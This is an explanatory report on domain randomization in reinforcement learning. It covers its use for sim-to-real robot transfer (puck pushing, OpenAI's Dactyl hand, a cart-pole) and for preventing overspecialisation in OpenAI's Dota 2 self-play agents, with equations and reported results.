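# Domain randomization and its two uses: coping with uncertain simulator parameters and preventing overspecialisation

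## What is domain randomization, and what are its two uses?

Domain randomization is a way of training an artificial agent in a simulator whose settings vary, rather than staying fixed as in ordinary training. The training program draws the settings at random from ranges the designer has chosen, usually afresh for every run of the task. One run may have a slippery floor and dim light, and the next a rough floor and glare. Most work on the method is in robotics, where engineers train a controller in simulation and then move it to a real machine. Builders of game-playing agents have also used it, to prevent overspecialisation.

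In their review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues trace domain randomization to the Monte Carlo method, which Metropolis and Ulam described in 1949 and which computes results by repeated random sampling. In robotics, they credit Jakobi and colleagues with arguably the first transfer of a controller from simulation to a real robot. Jakobi's team in 1995 added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors during learning. Recent methods differ mainly by varying the simulator's own parameters. They have also spread beyond physical machines. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies domain randomization to agents that call software tools, using noisy text instead of sensor noise and temporary errors from online services instead of unreliable motors.

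### Reinforcement learning in a simulator

A simulator is a program that computes what happens next. A physics simulator, for example, takes the positions and speeds of a robot's joints and the forces from its motors, and computes the positions and speeds a fraction of a second later. A video game's engine does the same for an invented world. The state is the condition of the world at one moment. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the agent's next action from what the agent has observed. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

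As it acts, the agent receives rewards, which are numbers the designer defines to measure progress at the task. Reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward over an episode. This takes a great deal of experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018), a post about a robot hand, a physical robot would need years of practice to learn to turn an object between its fingers. A simulator can run thousands of copies of the task at once without wearing out any hardware.

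Every simulator has parameters, the numbers and settings that determine how its world looks or behaves. LunarLander, a small standard test in which the agent has to bring a spacecraft down softly in a marked zone, has one for the strength of the main engine, with a default value of 13. A policy that has only ever practised at 13 may learn to time its burns for that engine and no other. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, let the strength vary between 8 and 20 instead. (They stopped at 8 because below about 7.5 the task has no solution.)

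### The training loop and its objective

Call the full list of randomised parameters ξ, the Greek letter xi, and call the distribution that the designer chooses for them p(ξ). Training then repeats four steps:

1. The training program draws a value of ξ from p(ξ) and sets up the simulator with it.
2. The policy acts in that world for one episode, while the program records the observations, actions and rewards.
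3. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy's internal weights, θ, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. In practice it pools a batch of episodes, each with its own ξ.
4. The program returns to step 1 and makes a new draw.

In LunarLander, the engine might have strength 9 in one episode and 17 in the next. Mehta and colleagues define domain randomization so that it may alter any part of the problem except the reward function and the rate at which future rewards lose value. The agent's task therefore stays the same, but some versions of the environment are much harder than others.

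Drawing simulator parameters once per episode is largely a convention. Muratore and colleagues call it the most common approach and note that it has no rigorous theoretical justification, though it does have practical ones. They give the example of a stack of cubes whose sides change length. If the program resizes the cubes once, before the episode begins, it can also move them so that they still touch. Resizing them at every time step would mean shifting them repeatedly, which would add motion to the stack and almost certainly harm training. Other researchers do draw more often, and *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) treats the frequency of the draws as a setting to tune.

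The quantity that the loop maximises has an exact form. In a single world ξ, the worth of a policy with weights θ is its expected return:

$$J(\theta,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and T is the number of steps in the episode. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; at γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over whatever chance events occur in the world and over any randomness in the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises this quantity for one fixed ξ. Domain randomization puts a second average around it:

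$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]$$

This outer average is the only mathematical difference. Tiboni, Protopapa and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots*, use the same objective for robots made of silicone and cables. They note that existing algorithms need almost no change, since it is enough to sample a new ξ at the start of each episode.

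Suppose, for example, that floors are either rough or slippery. Policy A earns 10 on rough floors and 0 on slippery ones, where it falls over. Policy B walks cautiously and earns 6 on both. If p(ξ) makes the two floors equally likely, A averages 5 and B averages 6, so training favours B. If four floors in five are rough, A averages 8 and training favours A. A parameter's range therefore has to be defined by the distribution over its values as well as its two endpoints. A policy with a high average can still do badly in a particular world, which matters if the agent will be deployed in only one.

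### Randomising appearance and randomising dynamics

Researchers usually classify randomisation by the part of the simulator it changes. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomisation, which changes how the scene looks to a camera (lighting, textures, backgrounds), from dynamics randomisation, which changes the physics (masses, joint friction, contact forces).

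*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) is an early and very thorough example of visual randomization. It trained a neural network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. For every training image, it randomized the number and shape of stray objects on the table; the position and texture of all objects on the table; the textures of the table, floor, background and robot; the number and position of the lights; the camera's position, angle and field of view; and the image noise. The textures were not meant to be realistic, and included plain random colours and gradients between two random colours. The network only estimated positions, so there was no policy or episode, but the principle is the same, with each image taking the place of an episode.

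Dynamics parameters change how the current state and action determine the next state, whereas appearance parameters change only what the agent observes of the state. A robot can therefore usually ignore a table's colour, but it may need to push differently depending on the table's friction. Muratore and colleagues report that colour patterns not found on any real object have made object detectors more robust, but they know of no research suggesting that physically impossible dynamics, such as bodies with negative mass, are useful. Such dynamics can also make the simulator numerically unstable.

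*Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) observes that many projects randomise both appearance and dynamics at once. This distinction describes what changes in the simulator, but doesn't explain why anyone would want to change it.

### Two reasons for doing it

In 2018 OpenAI described two systems that used domain randomization for different reasons. The June post (OpenAI, 2018) introduced OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that plays the video game Dota 2. In July, *Learning dexterity* introduced Dactyl, a robot hand that turns a block to show a chosen face.

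OpenAI couldn't give the simulator the right values for the robot hand's friction, damping and rolling resistance, which are hard to measure and drift as the robot wears. It therefore trained the policy on many plausible values, calling random values "a natural way to represent the uncertainties" about the physical system.

In Dota 2, the simulator is the game itself, so there are no uncertain parameters to cope with. The game's rules specify each character's health, speed and starting level. OpenAI still randomised these values, during training only, "to force exploration in strategy space". An agent that learns by playing against itself under constant conditions can settle into a narrow set of habits that work against an opponent with the same habits. When a character has an unusual amount of health, some of those habits stop working, so the agent has reason to try others. The later technical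 paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also discusses the randomised environment under the heading of exploration.

This report calls the first purpose the *uncertainty use* and the second the *generality use*, though these are not standard terms. In the uncertainty use, designers randomise parameters whose true values they do not know, so that the policy works whatever those values are. In the generality use, they randomise parameters they may know exactly, so that the agent meets more varied situations and becomes less overspecialised, meaning less reliant on features of its training conditions that the task does not require.

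The two uses differ in the designer's reason for randomizing, and a designer can have both reasons at once. OpenAI's post on the robot hand gives both in one sentence, which mentions uncertainty and adds that random values also prevent overfitting to a single simulated environment. Muratore and colleagues also describe domain randomization in both ways, as a guard against overfitting to particular simulations and, from a Bayesian point of view, as a representation of uncertainty.

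### How the uses differ

| | Uncertainty use | Generality use |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the parameter | Unknown, or known only roughly | May be known exactly |
| What the range stands for | A belief about the world | A set of training exercises |
| Where success counts | On one real system | Across many unfamiliar situations |
| What failure looks like | The real system behaves like none of the simulated ones | The agent does well in familiar situations and badly in strange ones |

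If the builders of a robot hand had a perfect measurement of every parameter, they would lose most of their reason to randomise friction and could train at the measured value. They would still have some reason to randomise, because a simulator with accurate parameters is still only an approximation of the world, as Muratore and colleagues stress. The builders of a Dota agent have had exact parameters from the beginning, but this doesn't reduce their need to randomise, because they do it to prevent overspecialisation.

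The two uses also differ in how closely the range needs to match reality. When the range represents a belief about the real system, engineers try to make it accurate. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual process as building a simulator close to the real environment, calibrating it against the physical system, and only then randomising, so that the random worlds cover the real one's variability. Engineers can even derive the distribution from measurements, whose statistical error indicates how widely each parameter should vary. When the range is a set of exercises, it doesn't need to be accurate. Giving a Dota character a starting health that never occurs in a real match may still be good practice. Random textures are harder to classify. Nobody believes that the laboratory table might be a gradient of two arbitrary colours, so the range looks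 much more like a set of exercises, even though the final test uses a real camera.

Dactyl's score was the number of times in a row the physical hand turned the block before it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached fifty. The policy's performance in simulation mattered only as preparation for this test. When a Dota agent is trained with randomized character health, the test differs from training in another way. Every character in a real match has its ordinary health, but the opponents and the positions they create vary. Using randomization for generality therefore also requires that practice with characters of unusual health carry over to play against unfamiliar opponents, which the training loop does not guarantee.

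When domain randomization is used to cope with uncertain simulator parameters, the basic requirement is coverage, meaning that the real parameters must lie inside the randomised ranges. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* writes this as P(ξ_real) > 0, so the distribution must give the real parameters, ξ_real, some chance of being sampled. Without coverage, even basic behaviour can fail. For example, Muratore and colleagues point out that a simulator that underestimates friction can produce motor commands too weak to get the robot moving. Changing the ranges cannot fix failures caused by an effect the simulator leaves out. Mehta and colleagues complain that when transfer fails, engineers have no clear way to find the cause and end up adjusting the ranges by trial and error.

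Randomization meant to prevent overspecialisation fails quite differently. Before OpenAI Five, OpenAI trained a one-on-one Dota bot using randomised characters. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes a public event where people played over 1,000 games against the bot and tried to beat it any way they could. One trick that worked was to repeatedly lure the computer-controlled soldiers on the bot's side into a chase as soon as they appeared, until dozens were following the player around the map and the bot eventually lost its tower. The players had found a situation unlike those in which the bot had learned to play. Inaccurate simulator parameters can't explain the defeat, because the simulator was the game itself.

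These differences need not appear in the code. OpenAI trained the hand and the Dota team with the same learning algorithm and the same training program, and you can't tell from a line that draws a parameter uniformly between two limits why the designer wrote it. The two uses differ in how J(θ) relates to what the designer wants. In the uncertainty use, the designer wants a high J(θ, ξ_real) but doesn't know ξ_real. If p(ξ) accurately reflects the designer's beliefs and the simulator is otherwise sound, J(θ) is the designer's best forecast of real performance, so maximising it is the obvious choice.

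When domain randomization is used for generality, the designer already knows the setting ξ₀ in which the agent will play and could maximise J(θ, ξ₀) directly. But training computes J(θ, ξ₀) only from the opponents and situations that happen to arise, and a policy can score well on those while being helpless against others. Averaging over other values of ξ indirectly widens the range of opponents and situations the agent meets in training. J(θ) is then a proxy for the agent's performance in situations nobody has listed, which nobody can write down as an objective, and only experiments can show how good a proxy it is.

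## How does randomising uncertain parameters help a robot outside the simulator?

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so a policy that earns a high reward in simulation may earn much less on the machine. The *sim-to-real gap* is the reward that a simulator-trained policy loses in the real world, compared with the best policy for that world:

$$\text{gap}(\theta)=\max_{\theta'}J_{\text{real}}(\theta')-J_{\text{real}}(\theta)$$

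Here J_real(θ) is the policy's expected return on the physical robot. Experimenters can estimate it by running the robot, but nobody knows the best return that something as complicated as a robot hand could achieve. They therefore usually report the difference between the same policy's results in simulation and in reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the performance gap, and uses "reality gap" for the mismatch between simulation and reality. A small performance gap doesn't show that a policy works, since a policy that fails equally badly in both has a gap of zero.

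Domain randomization leaves much of the mismatch in place and tries to train a policy that tolerates it.

### Why a policy tuned to one simulator fails on hardware

Some of the mismatch between simulator and robot comes from inaccurate parameters, such as mass or friction coefficient. The right values can also change while the robot is working. Motors heat up, and a battery's voltage drops under load, which lowers the torque the motors can deliver. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely include the battery, because its behaviour depends on its temperature, age and load.

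Contact is harder to get right because the equations are approximate. When a finger presses on a block, both surfaces deform a little, the friction changes with sliding speed, and the contact can switch between sticking and slipping. To save computing time, simulators usually replace all this with rigid surfaces that touch at single points, or with imaginary springs. A grip that holds in simulation may then slip on hardware. According to OpenAI, the simulator for its robot hand couldn't represent the soft rubber of the fingertips or the stretching of the tendons that pull the fingers. Adjusting the friction coefficient wouldn't make the simulated fingertips soft.

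Delays cause trouble too. A typical simulated motor delivers the requested torque at once, whereas a real one takes time to respond, has slack in its gears and may ignore very small commands. The computers that run the policy add more delay. While working on the hand, OpenAI's team noticed that one engineer consistently got much better results than everyone else with the same policy. His laptop was faster, which hid a timing bug.

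Simulators also tend to simplify sensor noise. They usually add an independent random error of a fixed size to each reading. Real errors are often larger in some situations than in others, and they tend to persist from one reading to the next, so averaging a few readings doesn't remove them.

Reinforcement learning makes these mismatches more harmful because it searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Xu and Tran (2026) describe an example in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, using a cart-pole, a motorised cart on a short track with a pendulum hinged to it. They trained a neural network to swing the pendulum up from its hanging position in a simulation with fixed parameters and no noise. The network succeeded in simulation, but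 on the real cart it drove the motor voltage from −6.5 to +9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds. The cart slipped, a plastic wheel broke, and the experiment ended after about two seconds. The simulation had barely penalised violent voltage changes because it didn't model wheels breaking.

### A puck on a table with unknown friction

The simplest version of the problem has one action and one uncertain parameter. A robot flicks a puck across a table, and the puck should stop after exactly 1 metre. If μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity, a puck launched at speed v travels a distance

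$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

An engineer who believes μ is 0.2 sets d to 1 metre and calculates a launch speed of about 1.98 metres per second. At that speed, the puck stops after 0.67 metres if μ is really 0.3 and slides for 2 metres if it is really 0.1.

Now suppose the engineer admits that μ could be anything between 0.1 and 0.3, with all values equally likely, and looks for the single launch speed with the lowest mean squared error. Writing k for v²/2g, the distance is k/μ and the mean squared error is

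$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{k}{\mu}-1\right)^2\right]=k^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\mu^2}\right]-2k\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\mu}\right]+1$$

For this range of friction, the average of 1/μ is about 5.49 and the average of 1/μ² is about 33.3. The error is lowest when k equals the first average divided by the second, which is about 0.165, compared with 0.2 for the launch tuned to μ = 0.2. The new launch speed is about 1.80 metres per second.

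| True friction | Stopping distance, launch tuned to μ = 0.2 | Stopping distance, launch tuned to the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 m | 1.65 m |
| 0.2 | 1.00 m | 0.82 m |
| 0.3 | 0.67 m | 0.55 m |
| **Mean squared error over the range** | 0.136 m² | 0.095 m² |

Training on the whole range cuts the average error by about 30%, even though the resulting slower launch beats the original only when μ is below about 0.18, roughly two-fifths of the range. On these slippery tables the original launch overshoots by as much as a metre. Squaring the errors makes such large misses count most, so shrinking them a lot lowers the average. The slower launch does somewhat worse on the rest of the range. In the nominal case, where μ is 0.2, the puck now stops 18 centimetres short, whereas the original launch got it exactly right.

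How much accuracy randomising loses in the nominal case depends on how wide the range is. If the engineer measured the table and narrowed μ to between 0.18 and 0.22, the best single launch would stop at 0.99 metres in the nominal case, so randomising would lose almost no accuracy.

A flick is also an unusually harsh test because the robot can't affect the puck after it leaves, whereas a robot that pushes the puck all the way can respond to how it moves.

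### Pushing a real puck

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a seven-jointed robot arm. The arm had to push a puck across a table so that it ended within 7 centimetres of a random target. The reward was 0 whenever the puck was close enough and −1 otherwise, so the policy got no guidance on how to push.

The team did little to calibrate the simulator, and the real and simulated arms' joints followed clearly different paths when given identical commands. They relied instead on randomising 95 parameters, many over very wide ranges. The mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter to four times its default value, and the damping in each joint from a fifth to twenty times its default. The puck's friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5, and its mass from 0.1 to 0.4 kilograms (the real puck weighed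 about 0.2). The training program drew these values once per episode, but redrew the sensor noise and the time between actions at every step. The irregular timing served as a simple model of delay.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised training, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomised training, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No randomisation, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

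The policy trained without randomisation did poorly even in simulation because the simulated tests used random dynamics. Comparing the top and bottom rows would overstate the effect of randomisation, because the best policy also had a memory of the episode so far, from which it could infer hidden parameters. Comparing the two policies without memory is fairer, and the difference between 67% and zero is still very large, though it comes from 22 trials. The close figures of 91% and 89% are also not quite comparable, because episodes lasted 200 steps on the real arm and 100 in simulation.

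Peng and colleagues then trained further policies with one group of parameters held fixed, to see which mattered most. Fixing the time between actions cut success on the real arm from 89% to 29%, and removing the sensor noise cut it to 25%. Fixing the puck's friction cut it to 48%, and fixing the masses of the arm's parts to 64%. The time between actions and the sensor noise seem to have mattered more here than friction, even though the task was to push a puck. Each of these policies had between 12 and 27 trials, so the exact order is uncertain.

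As a last test, the team attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck. The bag reduced the friction with the table, and its contents changed how the puck made contact. The policy still succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as without the crisps. The simulation never included a bag under the puck, so this is some evidence that randomising parameters over wide ranges can prepare a policy for effects that nobody modelled.

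### How OpenAI trained Dactyl

Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand, used the same approach on a much harder task. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a human-like hand with 24 degrees of freedom, driven by 20 motors that pull on tendons. An experimenter places a block on the palm, and the policy has to turn it to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a target orientation. It then gets a new target. The score is the number of successes in a row, up to 50, with 80 seconds allowed for each.

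About twelve times a second, the policy chooses how far to move each joint. It receives the fingertips' positions, tracked by motion-capture cameras, and the block's position and orientation. In some tests, the block's data came from tracking markers on it, and in others a separate neural network estimated them from three ordinary cameras. In training, the policy earned reward for turning the block closer to its target, with a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block. The team didn't use the hand's touch sensors because their readings also depend on air pressure and temperature and would have been difficult to simulate.

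Unlike the puck-pushing team, the Dactyl team calibrated their simulator carefully before randomising it. They moved each finger of the real hand to its limits and then back and forth, recorded a few minutes of this, and replayed the same commands in the simulator. They then adjusted 264 values, one at a time, to bring the simulated joint angles as close as possible to the real ones after a second of movement. They used the calibrated values as the centres of the randomised ranges. The team found that these centres had to be physically reasonable, even though the policy needed a lot of randomisation around them.

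| Parameter | Range, as a multiple of the central value |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Mass of the block and of the hand's parts | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Joint damping | 0.3 to 3 |
| Strength of the motors' response | 0.75 to 1.5 |

The training program drew these values at the start of each episode, and also shifted the joint limits and the direction and strength of gravity by small random amounts. A little sideways gravity has the same effect as tilting the hand. Friction varied by only 30% either way, compared with the fiftyfold range in the puck experiment.

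Many of the real hand's problems had no corresponding parameter in the simulator, so the team added rough versions of them:

- In each episode, every motor had a 50% chance of responding one step late, a delay of about 80 milliseconds.
- Commands to the joints passed through a simple model of the slack in the tendons.
- Fingertip markers sometimes froze for a second, because the real tracking system occasionally lost them.
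- Small random forces pushed the block, to represent whatever else was missing.

They also added noise to the policy's observations. Some of it stayed constant throughout an episode, like the error from a misplaced marker, and some changed at every step. For the network that located the block from camera images, they varied the lighting, the camera positions, and the materials and textures of everything in view.

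### What randomisation achieved on the real hand

To find out which of these measures mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to measure its contribution. They trained five policies, four of them without some or all of the randomisations, and gave each ten trials on the real hand with motion tracking. They interleaved the trials so that any change in the hand's condition would affect all five policies.

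| Training simulator | Mean successes | Median | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomisations | 18.8 | 13 | 50 |
| No observation noise | 15.1 | 8.5 | 45 |
| No physics randomisation | 3.5 | 2 | 7 |
| No unmodelled effects (delays, slack, random forces and so on) | 3.5 | 2 | 16 |
| No randomisations | 1.1 | 0 | 6 |

Ten trials is a small sample, and the fully randomised policy's scores ranged from 1 to 50, which is why its mean and median are so far apart. Each row also represents only one trained policy. Even so, six of the ten trials with full randomisation beat the best trial without physics randomisation, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

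Leaving out the delays, slack and random forces hurt performance as much as holding all the physics parameters constant. The team therefore needed to add crude imitations of effects the simulator lacked, as well as vary the parameters it already had. They suspected that a similar omission partly explained why the hand managed only a few rotations in a row with a ball, since they had not randomised anything to do with rolling.

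The result for observation noise is less clear, since a median of 8.5 against 13 could easily be luck. Motion tracking is very accurate, so a policy that relies on it has little noise to cope with. The camera network's estimates of the block's location were much noisier, and when the policy relied on them, training without observation noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5 and the mean from 15.2 to 5.9.

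Without randomisation, Dactyl's policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn to turn the block. With full randomisation, it needed about 100 years to reach the same performance. The simulations ran in parallel on thousands of processors, so training took 50 hours with full randomisation and an hour and a half without it. Most of Dactyl's training therefore went into coping with varied physics rather than learning to turn the block.

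### Dactyl in simulation and in reality

OpenAI's post announcing Dactyl reported successes on the real hand but not the same policies' scores in simulation, so readers couldn't tell how much performance dropped on hardware. The paper by Andrychowicz and colleagues compares the two, using 100 simulated trials and 10 real ones for each policy. All of the policies below trained with every randomisation.

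| Task | Simulation, mean (median) | Real hand, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block, motion tracking | 43.4 (50) | 18.8 (13) |
| Block, motion tracking, wrist locked | 44.2 (50) | 26.4 (28.5) |
| Block, cameras | 30.0 (33) | 15.2 (11.5) |
| Octagonal prism, motion tracking | 29.0 (30) | 7.8 (5) |

The policy's mean score on the real robot was 43% of its mean in simulation when turning the block, and 60% with the wrist locked. It was only 27% with the prism, for which the policy used randomisations that the team had designed for the block. The loss on the block is probably larger than these figures suggest, because trials stopped at 50 successes. At least half of the simulated trials reached that limit, since their median was 50, but only one of the ten real trials did.

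Domain randomization greatly narrowed the gap between simulated and real performance but did not close it. A policy trained with randomisation typically reached 13 targets on the real hand, while one trained without it typically reached none, even though it could do equally well in its own simulator.

Some of the remaining loss came from things missing from every simulated world. The block's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have. The most common failure was dropping the block while tilting the wrist down, and policies transferred better when the team locked that joint. The network that located the block also had a larger average position error on real images (9.3 millimetres) than on images from the program that produced its training data (3.1 millimetres), although errors in measuring the block's true position account for part of the difference.

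The hand kept breaking, and each repair could change how it behaved, so the scores for different tasks come from a hand in slightly different states. The table also does not measure the sim-to-real gap as defined above, because nobody knows what the best possible policy for that hand would have scored.

### Current practice in robotics

Eight years later, robotics researchers still use domain randomization, but usually as one part of a longer process. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend starting, as usual, with an accurate simulator and then applying domain randomization or a similar method. They also recommend testing the trained policy on the real robot, adjusting the simulator based on the results, and training again.

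Domain randomization has contributed to some of the field's best-known results since Dactyl, including walking robots and a drone that beat human champions in races. According to the review, system identification, the estimation of a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real system, has also repeatedly proved crucial in navigation, walking and manipulation. The puck example shows why the two methods work well together: better measurements allow a narrower range, which has smaller drawbacks. When the simulator's equations are themselves wrong, some teams train a neural network on real data to correct the simulator's predictions, including for high-speed drones and soft robots.

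Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, so training a policy that needs a hundred years of simulated practice is more practical than it was in 2018.

Robot hands are still trained this way. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, calls reinforcement learning in simulation the "workhorse" for turning objects in the hand. It traces the field's development from Dactyl through DeXtreme, a later system that trained a different hand on graphics processors, to recent work in which the robot collects its own data and a network learns from it how each joint actually moves. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses DeXtreme's cube-turning task as a benchmark. Its training randomises observation noise, delays and physical properties, much as Dactyl's did, but widens the ranges automatically as the policy improves. After 2 billion frames of training,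 its best method averaged 12.3 consecutive successes. That figure isn't comparable with Dactyl's 18.8 because the hand, the object and the amount of randomisation differ.

The cart-pole study is a more direct test on hardware, and its results are mixed. Xu and Tran trained one network without randomisation, in a simulator that closely matched their equipment, to keep the pendulum balanced once it was upright. An accurate simulator was enough for this task. The network worked on the real cart straight away, and recovered when someone tapped the pendulum up to about 14 degrees off vertical.

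Swinging the pendulum up was harder. After the wheel broke, they added a filter that smoothed the motor voltage and trained new controllers with different amounts of randomisation. They tested these controllers in simulation at several noise levels, then on the real cart. The table shows the simulated results at the highest noise level. The three randomised controllers in the table were trained with parameter ranges that widened gradually from zero.

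| Parameters randomised in training | Success in simulation with severe noise | Worked on the real cart? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82–83% | No |
| Three motor parameters, by up to 5% | 100% | Yes |
| Those three and the damping of the hinge, by up to 10% | 88% | No |
| All physical parameters, by up to 10% | 88% | No |

Some randomisation helped, but more of it hurt. This is what we would expect from the puck example when the true values are well known, as they were for this cart, because training on a wide range then sacrifices performance to prepare for conditions that never arise. But the controllers differed in several ways at once, including which parameters varied, by how much, and how quickly the ranges widened. Xu and Tran treat the result as evidence from a limited set of experiments. The one controller that worked could be identified from its simulated scores, but it was hard to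 predict from the scores that the others would fail on the real cart, because they had succeeded in more than 80% of noisy simulated trials.

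## Why randomise a game whose rules are known exactly?

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agents in the real game, so it didn't have to allow for uncertain physics. Valve, the game's publisher, occasionally changes the rules, but OpenAI moved its training to each new version. Randomising health or speed therefore trained the agents on conditions they would never face in a real match. It might still help because the agents learned by playing against versions of themselves.

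In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and computer-controlled soldiers march along them. Heroes collect gold by killing these soldiers and spend it on items that make them stronger. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five chose roughly 20,000 actions in that time.

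### How self-play narrows an agent's experience

OpenAI's agents learned by *self-play*, without being shown any human games. In self-play, an agent plays against copies of itself and adjusts its weights to win more often. The opponent is always about as strong as the agent, so even a beginner wins about half its games. According to OpenAI, the heroes walked aimlessly around the map in the first games, but after several days of training they consistently used basic human strategies.

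The drawback of self-play is that the opponent can do only what the agent has learned. If no copy of the agent buys a certain item early, the agent never learns to fight an opponent who has it early. This weakness doesn't lower the agent's reward in training because the situation never comes up.

Self-play can also produce habits that make sense only against copies of the same bot. In August 2017, OpenAI found that its newest one-on-one bot lost a lot of health at the start of each game because it was baiting its opponent into attacking too aggressively. The trick worked on other bots, but against a human it might have been just a bad start. Further self-play removed the habit, because the bot learned to counter the bait. Meanwhile, the team used an older version for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game.

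Self-play also risks going round in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock loses to a successor that always plays paper, which loses to scissors, which loses to rock. Each version beats the one before, but none is better against a mix of opponents. OpenAI calls this risk *strategy collapse*, in which the agent forgets how to play against most opponents because it needs only a few strategies to beat its latest predecessor.

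To prevent this, OpenAI Five played 20% of its training games against older versions of itself. As *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the training program gave each old version i a score qᵢ and chose it with probability proportional to e^(qᵢ). Whenever the current agent beat an old version, that version's score fell, so the agent played more of these games against old versions that could still beat it.

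Playing against old versions of the network can't expose it to a strategy that none of them used, but randomising the game can help. Suppose one hero starts with far less health than usual. The standard opening now gets it killed, so the copy of the network controlling it does better by hanging back, and the copy on the other side does better by chasing. Both gain experience of a lopsided fight that would rarely arise between equal heroes with the same habits. The same network controls both sides, but it behaves differently in different situations, so it becomes a more varied opponent for itself.

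### The one-on-one bot

OpenAI first randomised Dota while building its one-on-one bot. According to OpenAI's June 2018 account, its first agent defeated other bots in March 2017 but "got confused against humans". The team then randomised properties such as health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent began to beat humans. Later, when a test player was consistently beating the bot, the team added more randomisation, and the player started to lose.

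An earlier post from August 2017 gives dates for the bot's progress, using Dota's matchmaking rating to describe its opponents.

| Date in 2017 | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 May | A tester rated 1,500 (above 15% of players) thinks he is improving faster than the bot |
| Early June | The bot beats him |
| 30 June | The bot wins most games against a tester rated 3,000 (above 58% of players) |
| 8 July | The bot barely gets its first win against a semi-professional rated 7,500 (above 99.99% of players) |
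| 7–11 August | The bot beats six current and former professionals, including a former world champion |

This is very fast progress, but nobody can tell how much of it came from randomisation. At the time, OpenAI credited "every part of the system", including new features, better algorithms and more computing power. The posts don't give dates for the added randomisations or identify the tester who started losing. He may have lost because the bot had trained for longer, or because of another change made in the same weeks. OpenAI reported no parallel run without the randomisations, so the story is an anecdote from people who knew the system well rather than a controlled experiment.

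The professional player Pajkatt beat the bot in one game after buying an item called a magic wand unusually early. He baited the bot into attacking, then used the wand to help restore his health. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against someone with an early wand. OpenAI added Pajkatt's choice of items to the list used in training.

At the bot's public event, some people won by luring soldiers, and others by buying two cheap items that made them much faster than the bot at the start. If OpenAI's 2018 account has the order of events right, the bot had already trained with heroes of random speed. Perhaps this didn't protect it because a fast hero in training was still controlled by a copy of the bot, which may never have learned to use its speed as these players did. An agent trained with a randomised parameter can meet unusual values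 without seeing the most effective ways to use them.

OpenAI could have fixed each of these weaknesses by adding it to training, as it did with the wand. It expected this approach to fail in the five-player game, where strange situations are a normal part of play and nobody could list them all in advance.

### What OpenAI randomised in the five-player game

OpenAI Five inherited the one-on-one bot's randomisations and added others. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives three goals for them:

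- **Finding skills that rarely earn a reward.** Some skills need a long and exact series of actions. If twenty actions in a row have to be right, and the agent has an even chance with each, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the failures also cost it reward, it learns to stop trying.
- **Escaping local optima.** A local optimum is a strategy that beats every small variation on itself but is worse than something quite different. (The paper calls it a local minimum, because it thinks of training as reducing a loss.) An agent is more likely to get stuck in one if its environment is very repetitive.
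- **Coping with human strategies.** People play in many ways, so the agent needs to meet a wide variety of situations in training. Here OpenAI drew a direct parallel with moving robots from simulation to the real world.

The main randomisations were as follows.

| What varied | How it varied in training | Does it vary in real matches? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting attributes | Small random changes to each hero's level, gold, armour, speed, strength and so on | No |
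| Lane assignments | Each hero had to stay in a random subset of the lanes or pay a penalty | No |
| Health of Roshan, a powerful monster | Anywhere from zero to its full value | No, it starts with full health |
| Heroes | Five per team, drawn at random from a pool | Yes |
| Items | Random additions, removals and swaps in each hero's shopping list | Yes |

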